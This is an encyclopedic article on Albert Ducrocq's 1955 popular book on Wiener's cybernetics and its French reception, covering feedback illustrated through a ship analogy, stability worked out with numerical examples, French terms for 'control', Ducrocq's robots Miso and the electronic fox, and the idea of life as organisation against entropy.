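# Albert Ducrocq's "Découverte de la cybernétique" (1955) and its account of Wiener's science

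## Wiener's cybernetics in France before Ducrocq's book, 1947–1954

*Découverte de la cybernétique* ("Discovery of Cybernetics") is a popular science book by Albert Ducrocq (1921–2001), a French electronics specialist and science writer. The Paris publisher Julliard released it in 1955. It explains the ideas of the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who in 1948 gave the name cybernetics to the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener held that a thermostat, an anti-aircraft gun that follows its target and a nervous system all work on common principles, which a single theory could describe.

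In 1955, French readers could find Wiener's second, more popular book in translation, but they had to read English to get the full theory from Wiener himself. His founding book had been published in Paris, but in English, and it was not translated into French until 2014. It was also hard to read. Triclot's *La machine à gouverner* (2010) describes it as a mixture of difficult formulas and lofty philosophical prose. French authors therefore explained the subject themselves, and Ducrocq was neither the first nor the only one to do so. The full text of his book does not seem to be online, so knowledge of its contents rests mostly on the pages that Johnson quotes and cites in *'French' Cybernetics* (2014).

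### A founding book printed in Paris

In the spring of 1947 Wiener came to France for a mathematical congress at the University of Nancy. In Paris he had lunch with Enrique Freymann, director of the publisher Hermann, and talked at length about control and feedback in machines and living bodies. Freymann proposed that he write a book about it. According to Triclot, Wiener had always refused to write a general account of this kind, but he agreed. He wrote it over the summer in Mexico, while staying with his friend and collaborator Arturo Rosenblueth, and Freymann had the manuscript by the autumn.

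Wiener also had to name the field for the commission. He first thought of the Greek *angelos*, "messenger", but dropped it because of what "angel" means in English. He settled on "cybernetics", from *kubernētēs*, "steersman". He did not know that the French physicist André-Marie Ampère had already used *cybernétique* in 1834, for the science of government.

When the press of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Wiener's own university, heard of the manuscript, it objected and tried to recover the rights. The two publishers agreed to a joint release, with Hermann keeping the international rights. *Cybernetics: or Control and Communication in the Animal and the Machine* appeared on 22 October 1948. History of Information's *Norbert Wiener Issues "Cybernetics", the First Widely Distributed Book on Electronic Computing* notes that, oddly, the first edition of an American book in English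 came from a Paris press. Neither Wiener nor Freymann had expected it to sell, but it was reprinted five times in six months.

Johnson finds it surprising that nobody translated *Cybernetics*, given the influence the field had in France over the next two decades. The first French version came out at Seuil in 2014, and one of its three translators was Robert Vallée, who had founded the French society for cybernetics as a young man. Wiener wrote his second book, *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), for a lay public, and in *Cybernetics* he called it the "small popular companion" of the first. Pierre-Yves Mistoulon's French translation of this second book, *Cybernétique et société*, came out in 1952.

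### Control, feedback, information and entropy

According to Segal (2009), the central ideas of cybernetics are universal principles of regulation and a definition of information for describing them.

Control, in its simplest sense, means that one part of a system directs another. A timer that runs a boiler from six to eight every morning controls the boiler without measuring the temperature, so the boiler runs for two hours whether the house is freezing or already warm.

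A thermostat, by contrast, uses feedback, which means that information about the result (the actual temperature) returns to the input and changes the next action. If the thermostat is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 18, it detects the gap and switches the heating on. Once the room is warm enough, the heating goes off until the temperature drops again. Engineers call this negative feedback because it acts to reduce the difference between what the system does and what its user wants from it. Vallée, in *History of Cybernetics*, gives as the classic case the governor on James Watt's steam engine: when the engine turns too fast, spinning weights cut the steam supply. He adds that the target need not be fixed. A feedback system can also hold to a changing course despite unforeseen disturbances, which is the harder task that a ship's pilot faces.

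Feedback needs a signal, and a signal carries information. Wiener's generation adopted a measure of information, owed mostly to the American engineer Claude Shannon, that ignores the meaning of a message. It depends only on how unexpected the message is, or in other words, how many possibilities it rules out. News that an event of probability p has happened carries −log₂ p units of information, called bits. For example, each of eight equally likely messages has probability 1/8 and so carries −log₂ (1/8) = log₂ 8 = 3 bits. This means that three yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one message, because each answer halves the number of possibilities, from eight to four, to two, to one. News of something certain carries no information, since log₂ 1 = 0.

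When messages are not equally likely, Shannon measures their average information as −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. Four messages with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 carry 1.75 bits on average, compared with 2 bits if all four were equally likely. The receiver gets less information from a source whose output can be partly guessed.

Physicists already knew this formula. Apart from a constant and the base of the logarithm, it is the formula for entropy, which measures the disorder of a physical system by the number and likelihood of the states it might be in. In a closed system, one that exchanges nothing with its surroundings, entropy tends to rise. People and societies are not closed systems, and Brain Pickings (2018), paraphrasing Wiener, describes them as pockets of attempted order in a universe that tends toward disorder. Wiener's thesis, as quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Norbert Wiener's*,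 was that living individuals and some newer machines are "precisely parallel in their analogous attempts to control entropy through feedback". Shannon borrowed the word entropy for his average. The physicist Léon Brillouin and others argued that the likeness of the two formulas reflects a physical equivalence, but Vallée considers the question still unsettled.

### Dubarle and the machine to govern

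*Le Monde* published the first account of Wiener's cybernetics for the French public on 28 December 1948, nine weeks after the release of Wiener's book and one day after *Time* covered it in the United States. The article, by Dominique Dubarle, was headlined "Vers la machine à gouverner" ("Towards the machine to govern"). Dubarle (1907–1987) was a Dominican priest and philosopher who, according to Futuribles' *DUBARLE Dominique*, had trained in mathematical logic.

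Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021) reprints the article in full. Dubarle begins with the large American calculating machines, which fill more than a hundred square metres and calculate the path of a shell in thirty seconds, less time than the shell takes to land. A skilled human calculator would need at least two days. He thinks the arrival of such machines probably matters more than the atomic bomb. He groups them with other devices, some in use and others still under study: a reader for the blind, an automatic bibliography, the predictor that aims anti-aircraft fire, a machine to run a postal cheque office and a chess player. All of them, he writes, gather information and turn it into a decision or a piece of knowledge. He also compares a calculating machine's circuits to neurons and its relays to synapses.

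The article became famous for the idea in its last third. Dubarle asks whether, if a machine can predict an aircraft's path and play chess, another could collect the facts about production, markets and average human psychology and work out the best policy for a state. John von Neumann's mathematics of games suggested to him that it could. The state would become the best-informed player in every game, and everyone else would have to choose between near-immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan, without the state ever using force.

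Dubarle did not expect this soon, because there was too much information to collect and because human affairs resemble a game whose rules are incomplete and change during play, partly because the players react to the results. As an example, he cited the Gallup poll, which had failed to predict President Truman's re-election a few weeks earlier. He thought prediction could become stable only if most people were unaware of the game or willingly handed it to a few leaders. He feared a world city that would use deliberate injustice to secure the statistical happiness of the masses.

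Triclot credits Dubarle with seeing very early that the new machines processed information and did more than calculate, but notes that he missed the idea of a universal machine, which can take on any task when given a new programme. Dubarle's article also neither names nor explains feedback, a more serious omission for a reader trying to learn cybernetics. Anyone who discovered Wiener's science through *Le Monde* read about giant calculators and a political nightmare, but not about how a system corrects itself.

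### Journals, a conference and the Cercle

Dubarle himself soon became less alarmed. In September 1950 the Catholic-leaning review *Esprit* devoted an issue to "thinking machines" (*machines à penser*), the popular phrase for computers and robots. Its editor, Albert Béguin, took up the alarm of 1948 in an essay on "the age of robots". But in the same issue Dubarle assured readers that the means for a scientific government barely existed yet and that there was time to think about it. In Chile, a column of European cultural news, *Ecos culturales de Europa*, singled out four of the issue's essays.

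Other reviews followed, including *Critique*, *Les Temps modernes* and the *Nouvelle Revue française*, as did popular science magazines such as *Atomes*. The Communist press attacked cybernetics as a mystification imported from America. The Nobel laureate Louis de Broglie lent the subject his prestige. His 1951 article (Fondation Louis de Broglie, 1951) presents cybernetics as a group of theories, including those of calculating machines and signal transmission.

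French specialists could also hear the founders in person. The national research centre, the CNRS, held a conference on calculating machines and human thought in Paris from 8 to 13 January 1951. The printed programme, CNRS's *Les machines à calculer et la pensée humaine* (1951), opens with a section on large machines chaired by de Broglie. According to Mouyssinat's *Naissance de l'intelligence artificielle* (2019), the conference drew 268 participants from eleven countries. Wiener spoke on how a machine might recognise a shape. Two British researchers, Grey Walter and Ross Ashby, brought machines that imitated living things. Walter brought his artificial animals, and Ashby brought the homeostat, a device that restores its own balance after a disturbance. The American neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch objected to the conference's title, saying that brains are calculating machines but that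 the calculating machines people have built are not yet brains. The proceedings, 570 pages in French, came out only in 1953, and Mouyssinat thinks few people read them.

The people who would write the French books on cybernetics knew one another through a learned society, the Cercle d'études cybernétiques ("Circle for Cybernetic Studies"). Robert Vallée, a young graduate of the École polytechnique, started it with de Broglie as president. Sources disagree on the year. Triclot, Mouyssinat and *Professor Robert Vallée*, a profile in the journal *Kybernetes*, give 1950. Johnson gives 1949, as does Le Roux's *Une histoire de la cybernétique en France (1948-1975)* (2018) in the title of its chapter *Le Cercle d'études cybernétiques (1949-1953)*. The earlier date has better support because Le Roux's book is the most detailed history of the field.

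The Cercle held fourteen sessions between 1951 and 1953. Its members included Dubarle, the calculating-machine pioneer Louis Couffignal, the mathematician Georges-Théodule Guilbaud, and the science writers Pierre de Latil and Albert Ducrocq. An earlier article by Le Roux, *L'impossible constitution d'une théorie générale des machines?* (2009), adds the architect Jacques Lafitte and the mathematician Jacques Riguet, who, like Couffignal, each had their own general theory of machines. Wiener was in touch with the group. In *Norbert Wiener in the Early 1950s* (1994), Vallée recalls meeting him in Paris in 1951 and 1953.

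### The French books before 1955

Latil, born in 1905, also wrote science books for children. His *La Pensée artificielle* ("Artificial Thought"), which one library catalogue lists as Latil's *Introduction à la Cybernétique* (1953), was a 333-page book in a Gallimard series headed by the biologist Jean Rostand. The catalogued copy is marked as the eleventh edition and dated 1953, a rough sign that the book sold quickly. Latil called cybernetics an "explosive science" and compared its effect with that of the atomic bomb. He argued that atomic weapons had confirmed theories physicists had built up slowly, while cybernetics had suddenly affected many sciences at once.

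Guilbaud (1912–2008) was an applied mathematician who worked with the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss and introduced the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan to cybernetics. His *La cybernétique* (1954) was number 638 in *Que sais-je?*, a series of cheap pocket introductions. More than half of the book deals with the mathematics of information. Johnson considers this unbalanced and thinks it probably explains why the publisher replaced the book with one by Couffignal in the early 1960s. The philosopher Raymond Ruyer criticized the new science in *La Cybernétique et l'origine de l'information* (1954).

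Triclot names Latil's book as the first in French on cybernetics, but that depends on what counts as a book on cybernetics, because Ducrocq had already been publishing on related subjects for a year. A French defence library catalogues Ducrocq's *Appareils et Cerveaux électroniques* (1952) ("Electronic Devices and Brains"), 177 pages in Hachette's "Library of Marvels", under cybernetics, electronics and servomechanisms, which are powered devices that carry out a control signal. Ducrocq's *L'Ere des robots* (1953) ("The Age of Robots"), 287 pages from Julliard, has the heading "cybernetic industry". These headings place Ducrocq among the earliest French writers on the machines associated with Wiener's theory, but they do not prove that either book taught the theory itself.

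Ducrocq had come to the subject from military technology. His first book, as a friend recalls in *Adieu au maître* (Société astronomique de France, 2001), was about German secret weapons. By the early 1950s he was also building machines, including an electronic fox on wheels. Johnson judges him probably the most technically learned of the three popular authors, ahead of Latil and the mathematician Guilbaud. Julliard published *Découverte de la cybernétique*, an electronics specialist's account, in 1955, when French readers could already choose between Latil's long survey and Guilbaud's short mathematical primer.

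## How the 1955 book explained command, feedback and information

Ducrocq explained cybernetics using the example of a ship. The science's name already referred to steering, and Wiener had chosen it partly because ships' steering engines were among the earliest and best-developed feedback mechanisms. Ducrocq's ship had a captain, a pilot and a helmsman, and he drew the orders and reports passing between them as a block diagram, the kind of chart engineers use to show how signals travel through a system.

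### The captain, the pilot and the helmsman

Johnson reproduces and explains the diagram. The captain tells the pilot the ship's goal (*but*), which is where it must go. The pilot works out the sequence of actions that should bring it there (*programme*) and passes orders to the helmsman, who represents the means of action (*moyens d'action*). This arrangement would be enough if the sea were perfectly predictable.

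In practice the ship drifts, which gives the pilot a second job. The difference between the planned and actual course is the deviation (*écart*). The pilot watches the ship, notices the deviation (*perception de l'écart*) and sends the helmsman correcting signals (*signaux d'asservissement*). Ducrocq calls the pilot in this role a *discriminateur*, which Johnson explains as a filter of information.

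Ducrocq drew the feedback loop in dotted lines on the diagram and labelled it *boucle d'asservissement*. It runs from the ship's movement to the pilot's perception, then through the correcting signal to the helmsman and back to the ship's movement. The loop keeps the ship to the goal that the captain sets from outside it.

Ducrocq considered only this corrected kind of control truly cybernetic, and on page 209 he called it "asservissement réel", real servo-control. Johnson quotes no reason for the restriction, but the diagram suggests one. A helmsman following a calculated programme obeys perfectly even while the ship heads for the rocks, because the ship's position cannot change his next order. Ducrocq also described a mechanical version of the problem, in which the slack (*jeu*, "play") between the parts in a long chain of gears and levers soon ruins the machine's precision. Factories had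 therefore kept workers to watch the result and correct it.

Guilbaud had used the same image in 1954, quoting the eighteenth-century navigator Bougainville, who said that a pilot's job was to see that the helmsmen followed the captain's route. Wiener's own example from ships is a smaller loop, the steam steering engine. A linkage compares the position of the wheel with that of the tiller and keeps the steam valves open until the two match. If friction holds the tiller back, the gap persists and more steam enters, so the engine works almost equally well under light and heavy loads. This loop makes the rudder follow the wheel, and on a real ship it can operate inside Ducrocq's loop, which makes the ship follow its route.

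### A course correction in numbers

The figures in this example are not Ducrocq's. Suppose a ship is 10 degrees off course and each correction halves the remaining deviation. The deviation falls to 5 degrees, then 2.5, then 1.25. The pilot does not need to know why the ship drifted to make these corrections.

If a current also pushes the ship another 2 degrees off course in each interval between corrections, the ship without feedback is 30 degrees off after ten intervals. Feedback stops the error from growing but does not remove it. The deviation goes from 10 degrees to 7, 5.5 and 4.75, and settles at 4, where a correction of 2 degrees exactly cancels the push.

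The strength of the correction matters too. If the pilot removes a fraction k of the deviation each time, and there is no current, the deviation after n corrections is

eₙ = (1 − k)ⁿ e₀,

where e₀ is the deviation at the start. With k = 1, one correction puts the ship on course. With k = 1.5, the ship swings past its course but still closes in on it: 10, −5, 2.5, −1.25. With k = 2 it swings between 10 and −10 forever. Beyond that, each swing is larger than the last. A pilot who corrects by two and a half times the deviation takes the ship from 10 degrees to −15, then 22.5, then −33.75. The corrections shrink the deviation only if k lies between 0 and 2.

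Delay makes this worse. If the pilot always works from the previous reading, the first correction comes one interval late. The full correction, k = 1, which was ideal before, now gives 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10, 10 and so on indefinitely. When the ship is back on course, the pilot is still responding to the earlier 10 degrees and pushes it off the other side. With this delay, k must stay below 1 for the swings to die out.

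Wiener warns of this problem in the introduction to *Cybernetics*. If there is a delay and the feedback is too abrupt, the rudder overshoots, the next correction overshoots further the other way, and the mechanism goes into "a wild oscillation or hunting" and breaks down. He adds that engineers understood the problem very well in quantitative terms, and refers readers to a 1946 textbook on servomechanisms.

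The mathematics was much older. In 1868 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell used differential equations to describe several regulating devices and determined their stability from the roots of an associated algebraic equation. If a root has a positive real part, a disturbance will grow. *L'ingénieur Nicolas Minorsky (1885–1970) et les mathématiques pour l'ingénierie navale* (Petitgirard, 2015) traces how this work was applied to ships. Minorsky, a Russian naval engineer who had emigrated to the United States, published a theory of automatic steering in 1922, and trials on the battleship USS *New Mexico* tested it. Historians remember his paper for its analysis of what engineers now call PID control, which combines corrections proportional to the present deviation, to the sum of past deviations and to the rate at which the deviation is changing. In the example with the current, the sum of past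 deviations would keep growing until the correction removed the leftover 4 degrees. The correction for the rate of change lets the pilot ease off before the ship overshoots.

None of the passages that Johnson quotes or summarises from Ducrocq deals with delay or the conditions for stability. On delay, Johnson cites Latil, who discussed it explicitly. Ducrocq may have covered both subjects elsewhere in his book, which has well over two hundred pages, but his ship scheme omits them. The scheme shows who informs whom, and it separates choosing a goal from reaching it, a distinction that many accounts of "thinking machines" did not make. However, it does not show how quickly or how strongly the pilot responds, so a reader who knew only the diagram could easily conclude that feedback always helps.

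### The automatic pilot

Ducrocq writes that in 1930 flying was still an art, and a pilot handled an aircraft much as a rider handles a horse. Less than twenty-five years later, pilots saw, judged and acted through radar and other electronic equipment, some of it on the ground.

An aircraft moves in three dimensions, and a deviation on one axis causes a deviation on another, as when banking makes it turn. Ducrocq therefore described the automatic pilot as a "véritable asservissement couplé", a true coupled servo-control. The mechanism measures the aircraft's movement, compares it with the programmed course and corrects the difference. It does the work that the pilot and the helmsman do on a ship, but someone else chooses the destination.

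Another invented example shows how correctors that work well alone can fail when their deviations are coupled. Suppose two correctors each halve their own deviation at every step, but each deviation also adds 30 per cent of its size to the other. Starting from 10 and 0, the deviations go to 5 and 3, then 3.4 and 3, then about 2.6 and 2.5, and the aircraft slowly settles. If each deviation instead adds 60 per cent, they go to 5 and 6, then 6.1 and 6, then about 6.7 and 6.7, and keep growing. Johnson reports that Ducrocq recognised the coupling, but not whether he explained this danger.

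### A candle flame and a hydrogen bomb

A pilot's orders steer a heavy ship, though the pilot supplies almost none of the energy that moves it. According to Johnson, all three French authors make the point that the chain from command to execution amplifies in this way. A signal needs very little energy to carry a programme, and a powered mechanism at the receiving end does the heavy work.

On page 224, Ducrocq gives the example of a candle flame that sets off a hydrogen bomb. A photoelectric cell turns the flame's light into a weak electric current. Amplifiers strengthen the current until it can operate relays, which are switches that let one circuit close another, and the last circuit fires the bomb. The flame determines whether the bomb explodes but supplies none of the explosion's energy, which was already stored in the bomb.

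The example clearly shows that information and energy are different quantities. If the flame is as likely to be lit as not, the cell receives one bit, and it would still receive one bit if a searchlight replaced the candle. But the example does not show how to measure information when there are more than two alternatives or when some are more likely than others. Johnson reports no formula for this from Ducrocq's book.

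Louis de Broglie took a similar approach in *Sens philosophique et portée pratique de la Cybernétique* (1951), where he suggested calling cybernetics the science of *déclenchements*, or triggerings, in which a tiny amount of energy starts or changes something vastly larger. His examples were the governor that keeps a powerful turbine at its normal speed and a telegram that makes a commander-in-chief launch a decisive battle. He also pointed out that a person who sends news by telegram still knows it afterwards, whereas a body that gives up energy no longer has it. For this reason he objected to treating information as entropy with its sign reversed, since in physics one body gains negative entropy only if another loses it.

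Triggering, however, is a poor definition of cybernetics by Ducrocq's own standard, because it lacks the feedback loop he insisted on elsewhere. Unlike de Broglie's governor, the candle and the bomb have no such loop. The example illustrates command and amplification very well, and Johnson rightly places it under one-way control.

### French words for "control"

Most of Wiener's vocabulary, such as *communication*, *signal*, *code*, *message* and *information*, passed easily into French. "Control" did not, because the French *contrôle* ordinarily meant checking, as in the inspection of train tickets. Language Hat's blog post *counter roll*, quoting the *Oxford English Dictionary*, traces the French word to a duplicate roll that clerks kept for cross-checking. It meant verification by 1419 and also had a sense of direction or management by 1580. De Broglie had to specify that he meant *contrôle*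 "au sens anglais du mot", in the English sense. Le Robert's entry for *contrôler* still marks the sense of regulating, starting or stopping a machine as an anglicism.

The difference matters because checking comes after an action and directing comes before it. Johnson shows that the French authors used several words for the English idea, each covering part of it.

*Commande* conveys the idea of directing an action, in which the order comes first and the action follows, as when a timer starts a boiler. It does not include the return of information, so it cannot by itself convey what Wiener meant by "control".

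*Asservissement*, from the Latin *servus*, "slave", keeps the idea that one mechanism obeys another. Authors disagreed on whether it also implied feedback. For Guilbaud, it was enough that one part of a machine gave form to the work of another, as a master commands while the slave gets tired. By that definition, the candle and the bomb would qualify. Ducrocq's strict sense requires a feedback loop, and later usage agrees with his, though there is no sign that he influenced it. In the entry for *asservissement* in Quebec's official term bank, run by the Office québécois de la langue française, the desired state is compared with the real one and the signal depends on the measured *écart*, or difference. A note adds that some authors include the amplification of power. The International Electrotechnical Commission's 2013 definition of *closed-loop control* likewise involves measuring a quantity,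 comparing it with a reference and adjusting it.

The Office québécois de la langue française treats *régulation* as a special case of *asservissement* in which the reference value is fixed or changes slowly. Both words fit a thermostat, but only *asservissement* fits an anti-aircraft gun that follows an aircraft, because its target moves.

The three authors sometimes wrote *contrôle*, and Johnson finds that they used it both for one-way command and for continuous correction. They also had several choices for "feedback". *Rétro-action* was the most general, and Latil and Guilbaud also kept the English word and explained it. Ducrocq's diagram uses only words related to *asservir*. These show a French reader at once that the loop secures obedience, but they also give ordinary and corrected obedience nearly the same name, which is presumably why Ducrocq needed to add "real". French still uses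 two words for "control" in the IEC's *International Electrotechnical Vocabulary (IEV)*, where the part titled "Control technology" in English is "Technologie de commande et de régulation" in French.

### A French ancestry

Johnson argues that these books "domesticated" cybernetics by turning an American science into something recognisably French. His evidence includes their choice of words and of intellectual ancestors. Ducrocq reminded readers on page 11 that Ampère had used the name before Wiener. Later he cited Descartes for comparing animals to machines and Pascal for his calculating machine. He also mentioned the physiologist Claude Bernard and, from his own time, Couffignal's work on binary calculation. Johnson does not dispute any of these references, but argues that together they gave an "Anglo-Saxon" science a French and European past.

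The link to Ampère is the weakest as intellectual history, because he had social rather than mechanical regulation in mind, as the American Society for Cybernetics stresses. He supplied a word but not a theory of feedback. The date is also uncertain, since Johnson cites the 1834 volume of Ampère's essay on the classification of the sciences, while MacTutor's *The future science of government should be called "la cybernétique" (1843)* gives the year the second part appeared.

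Pascal has a better claim, but he was not a French addition, since Wiener had already mentioned him as Leibniz's predecessor and noted his interest in building computing machines. Wiener chose Leibniz, the German philosopher, as the "patron saint" of cybernetics for his ideas of a universal symbolism and a calculus of reasoning, but Leibniz does not appear in the French genealogy that Johnson reconstructs.

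Johnson connects this search for ancestors with a sense that France had fallen behind the English-speaking countries, partly because the war had isolated its scientists. Latil argued hardest for the French origins of cybernetics. Ducrocq acknowledged that France lagged in computers, so his list of forebears was not a claim that France led the field.

The vocabulary is weaker evidence of domestication than the ancestry, because French writers chose to cite Ampère but had to translate "control" with the words their language offered. Johnson has better evidence for his claim that the French authors defined and classified machines more systematically than Wiener did. Ducrocq, for example, described the human body and the factory using the same three posts he had used for the ship.

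## Living things and machines, from the electronic fox to the definition of life, 1951–1956

Before he compared the human body to a ship, Ducrocq had built machines that behaved a little like animals. The robot-history page *1951-54* dates them to those years and names five: Miso, Barbara, Cesare, Felapton and Job. Barbara, Cesare and Felapton are medieval code words that helped students remember valid forms of argument. Miso's name comes from the Greek for "hate". Latil explained that the robot got this name because it shrank from anything that came near it. Job was the electronic fox, which survives at the Musée des Arts et Métiers in Paris.

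The dates are approximate. Latil wrote that Ducrocq made Miso at Versailles in 1952 from Meccano parts, while a blog post, *philidog, miso and more vehicles*, gives 1950. The fox existed by 1953, since a version of it is on the cover of *L'Ere des robots*.

Ducrocq described Miso and the fox in a signed account whose original place of publication is uncertain. The best clue to its source is a photo caption in *L'Ere des robots*, which mentions Miso's perfect symmetry, its twelve "papilles périphériques" (sensors around the edge) and a system of chains in nearly the same words. But Ducrocq may have reused his own phrases, so the match doesn't prove that the account came from that book. Nothing connects the account with *Découverte de la cybernétique*.

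### Miso's turning memory

Miso sensed objects electrically, on the principle of a mine detector, using twelve metal plates around its edge. When a hand or almost any other object came near a plate, the current in an electronic tube changed and operated a relay. Miso used only the five or six plates at the front at any moment. If they detected an obstacle, it stopped and turned on the spot until the way ahead was clear. Later versions also had touch contacts, because the plates missed good insulators, and a feeler that kept the robot off steep slopes.

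Ducrocq was most interested in which way Miso turned. In Grey Walter's robot tortoises, an obstacle always started the turning motor in the same direction. Ducrocq added a reversing switch and let past turns control it. A metal disc moved one way when the robot turned right and back when it turned left, so its position recorded the robot's net rotation. At the next obstacle, a contact on the disc selected the side with the smaller total. If Miso had turned 50 degrees right and then 30 degrees left, it would turn left again. Ducrocq described the robot as an animal that dislikes turning and has bad memories of the side it has turned to most.

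He then added what he called a habit. Starting a turn moved the disc by an extra 10 degrees, however small the turn was, like the fixed charge at the start of a taxi ride. In his example, Miso has made right turns of 15, 20 and 15 degrees and one left turn of 60. He does not give the order, but the robot's own rule would produce these turns if the left turn came first:

| Turn | Right and left totals, no charge | Right and left totals, 10-degree charge |
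|---|---|---|
| Left 60 | 0 and 60 | 0 and 70 |
| Right 15 | 15 and 60 | 25 and 70 |
| Right 20 | 35 and 60 | 55 and 70 |
| Right 15 | 50 and 60 | 80 and 70 |
| Next choice | Right | Left |

The charge flips the choice because it makes three small turns count for more than one large one. The disc does not store the two totals, only the difference between them:

D = (R + c·n) − (L + c·m),

where R and L are the degrees turned right and left, n and m are the numbers of right and left turns, and c is the charge. Miso turns left when D is positive and right when D is negative. In the example, D = (50 + 3c) − (60 + c) = 2c − 10, so any charge above 5 degrees sends the robot left.

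This is feedback even in the strict sense Ducrocq required in 1955, because the disc measures a deviation, the excess of turning to one side, and the next turn counteracts it.

### The fox with five senses

Ducrocq thought that earlier electronic animals had only reflexes, because each perception led automatically to an action. Philidog, an electric dog that Philips showed in 1928, was one such machine. According to a 1957 article from the magazine *Atomes*, which *philidog, miso and more vehicles* reprints, light on one eye started one motor and light on the other eye started the other. With light on both eyes, the dog rolled straight ahead until it was half a metre from the lamp. Ducrocq wanted the fox's next action to depend on several senses at once and on what had happened to it before. He regarded such a machine as an elementary model of a real artificial brain.

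The fox weighed 4 kilograms, ran on three wheels and could turn its head through 180 degrees. A switch sent the battery current either to the driving motor, which moved the fox, or to the motor that turned its head to explore.

Two photocells with blinkers gave the fox sight. A single photocell gives the same reading whether a lamp becomes four times as strong or moves to half the distance, so Ducrocq used two directional cells to let the fox respond differently to the two cases. A microphone gave it hearing, and a variable resistor in the neck registered the position of the head. Touch came from contacts that closed when something pressed against the head. The fifth sense, which Ducrocq called *flair* (scent), detected nearby objects rather than smells. The muzzle was a metal plate that worked in the same way as Miso's plates.

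Touch had priority because the fox had to stop when it walked into an obstacle, regardless of what it saw or heard. The touch contacts therefore worked the switch directly, which Ducrocq compared to a reflex. Sight, hearing and head position all influenced a single electric current, which worked a relay that switched the fox between walking and exploring.

The relay opened when the current fell below 0.50 milliamp but closed again only at 1 milliamp. In Ducrocq's example, the fox is facing a light and the current is 0.51 milliamp. The relay is already closed and stays closed, so the fox has "decided" to walk. Then a faint sound briefly pushes the current below 0.50, the relay opens, and the fox starts to explore. When the sound stops, the current can return to 0.51, but this is too little to close the relay, so the fox keeps exploring.

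Between 0.50 and 1 milliamp, the fox can behave either way at the same current, depending on what happened before. Engineers call this hysteresis. Many thermostats also have separate thresholds for switching the heating on and off, which keeps them from clicking back and forth. The fox does more than a thermostat because it weighs several inputs against one another, and Ducrocq wrote that combining the three senses reproduced judgement. But the circuit cannot detect whether the sound mattered or whether stopping was a mistake, and people usually expect judgement to include some such ability.

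### Integrative memory

Ducrocq considered memory the most important element of a mental act, and he distinguished two kinds. One is a recording, such as a phonograph record, which keeps signals in order and can play them back. The other, integrative memory, keeps only their combined effect. He imagined it as an initially flat surface that every event dents a little. A person forgets the details of each event, but the shape of the surface remains and makes up that person's outlook.

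In the fox, a small motor did this work. Ducrocq named it the *caractériel*, from the French word for character. While the fox was exploring, the motor could run, turning a variable resistor that set the sensitivity of one amplifier tube. After enough exploring, the same light and sound could produce a different current and so a different choice. As Ducrocq put it, the fox would have "lived" in the meantime. The motor switched itself off after a certain time. While it was off, the fox's character stayed fixed and only the battery voltage still altered its responses. Ducrocq compared these variations to changes of mood.

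How much the past counted also depended on the position of the fox's head. Its stored setting mattered most when it looked straight ahead, and its senses mattered most when its head was fully turned. Ducrocq also interrupted the fox's senses, because he believed that the human brain takes in information only 10 to 12 times a second. He thought this explained why a dozen pictures a second look like continuous film. At intervals counted by a rear wheel, the fox's senses shut off while its head swung round. They normally came back when the head reached the end of its swing, where the past counted least, and the fox then saw the world "avec un esprit nouveau", with a fresh mind.

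Miso's disc had already worked as an integrative memory. A disc that stands 20 degrees to the right may have got there through one turn of 20 degrees or through turns of 50 degrees right and 30 left, and its position doesn't show which. But the disc was there to even out the turns, whereas in Ducrocq's description nothing in the fox compares its new sensitivity with a goal. The fox's memory is not learning, because experience changes the fox without making it better at anything.

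Ducrocq called the fox an elementary scale model. He pointed out that it had two photocells, while the human retina has 140 million cells, and he put the number of neurons in the brain at about 10 billion. He expected later machines to make his own tinkering look very poor. He foresaw artificial animals becoming robot slaves, but he also valued them as working analogies that could help people study the nervous system.

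### The body as captain, pilot and helmsman

In *Découverte de la cybernétique*, Ducrocq applies the ship scheme to the human body. He writes on page 26 that a person wears the costumes of the captain, the pilot and the helmsman in turn or all at once, and that this mixing of roles makes human action astonishingly supple. Johnson adds two examples from the next page: the many movements of the hand, and walking upright, which is harder than it looks.

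Reaching for a cup shows what the three posts could be in a body. The wish for a drink sets the goal, the nervous system plans the movement, and the muscles carry it out, while signals from the eyes and the sense of touch show how far the hand still has to go. If this is right, a movement should go wrong when those signals stop or arrive late, even if the muscles are healthy. Some illnesses fit this prediction, such as de Broglie's example of ataxia, a loss of coordination that he attributes to disturbed transmission in the nervous system. The analogy is useful here because it gives a doctor reason to look for a fault in the signals as well as in the limb.

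Ducrocq's scheme is less useful for explaining the ship's captain, who chooses a destination for reasons of his own. A diagram of steering can leave those reasons out, but a theory of the body has to explain why anyone wants a drink, and the scheme starts only after the goal is set.

On page 230, Ducrocq cites the nineteenth-century physiologist Claude Bernard, who used the term *milieu intérieur*, or internal environment, for the fluid around the body's cells. The body keeps this fluid stable while conditions outside change. Johnson explains that Ducrocq and Latil both saw Bernard's idea as an early formulation of homeostatic regulation, in which a system holds some quantity steady.

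Bernard is a much better ancestor for cybernetics than Ampère because he described regulation in living bodies. But stability alone does not prove feedback. A deep cellar stays at almost the same temperature all year because the earth around it warms and cools slowly, and nothing in the cellar measures or corrects the temperature. Sweating and shivering are better evidence of feedback because they start when body temperature departs from normal and push it back.

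### Life against entropy

Ducrocq makes his boldest claim about living things on page 227, where, following Wiener, he defines life as organisation against entropy and calls it "la réalisation naturelle de la cybernétique" (the natural realisation of cybernetics). Johnson reports this in one sentence of a footnote, without the surrounding argument.

An organism can resist entropy because it is not a closed system. It takes in food and gives off heat and waste, and its surroundings gain more disorder than it avoids. De Broglie had already described life in much the same way, as a struggle to maintain a very improbable arrangement of matter, the organism, until its molecules finally scatter. Reproduction prolongs the struggle beyond one lifetime.

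He also used a thought experiment by James Clerk Maxwell to explain how information might help in this struggle. Maxwell imagined a tiny being, later known as Maxwell's demon, at a small door between two containers of gas at the same temperature. The demon lets only fast molecules through in one direction and only slow ones in the other. One side becomes hot and the other cold, apparently without any work, and the entropy of the gas falls.

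Léon Brillouin, whose argument de Broglie followed, pointed out that the demon cannot see the molecules in a gas at a uniform temperature, because the radiation is the same in every direction and reveals nothing. The demon needs a torch hotter than the gas, and using the torch raises entropy outside the gas by at least as much as the sorting lowers it inside. The demon can turn information into order only after using energy to get the information. The same holds for a cell or a thermostat, so feedback can maintain order only as long as something supplies it with energy.

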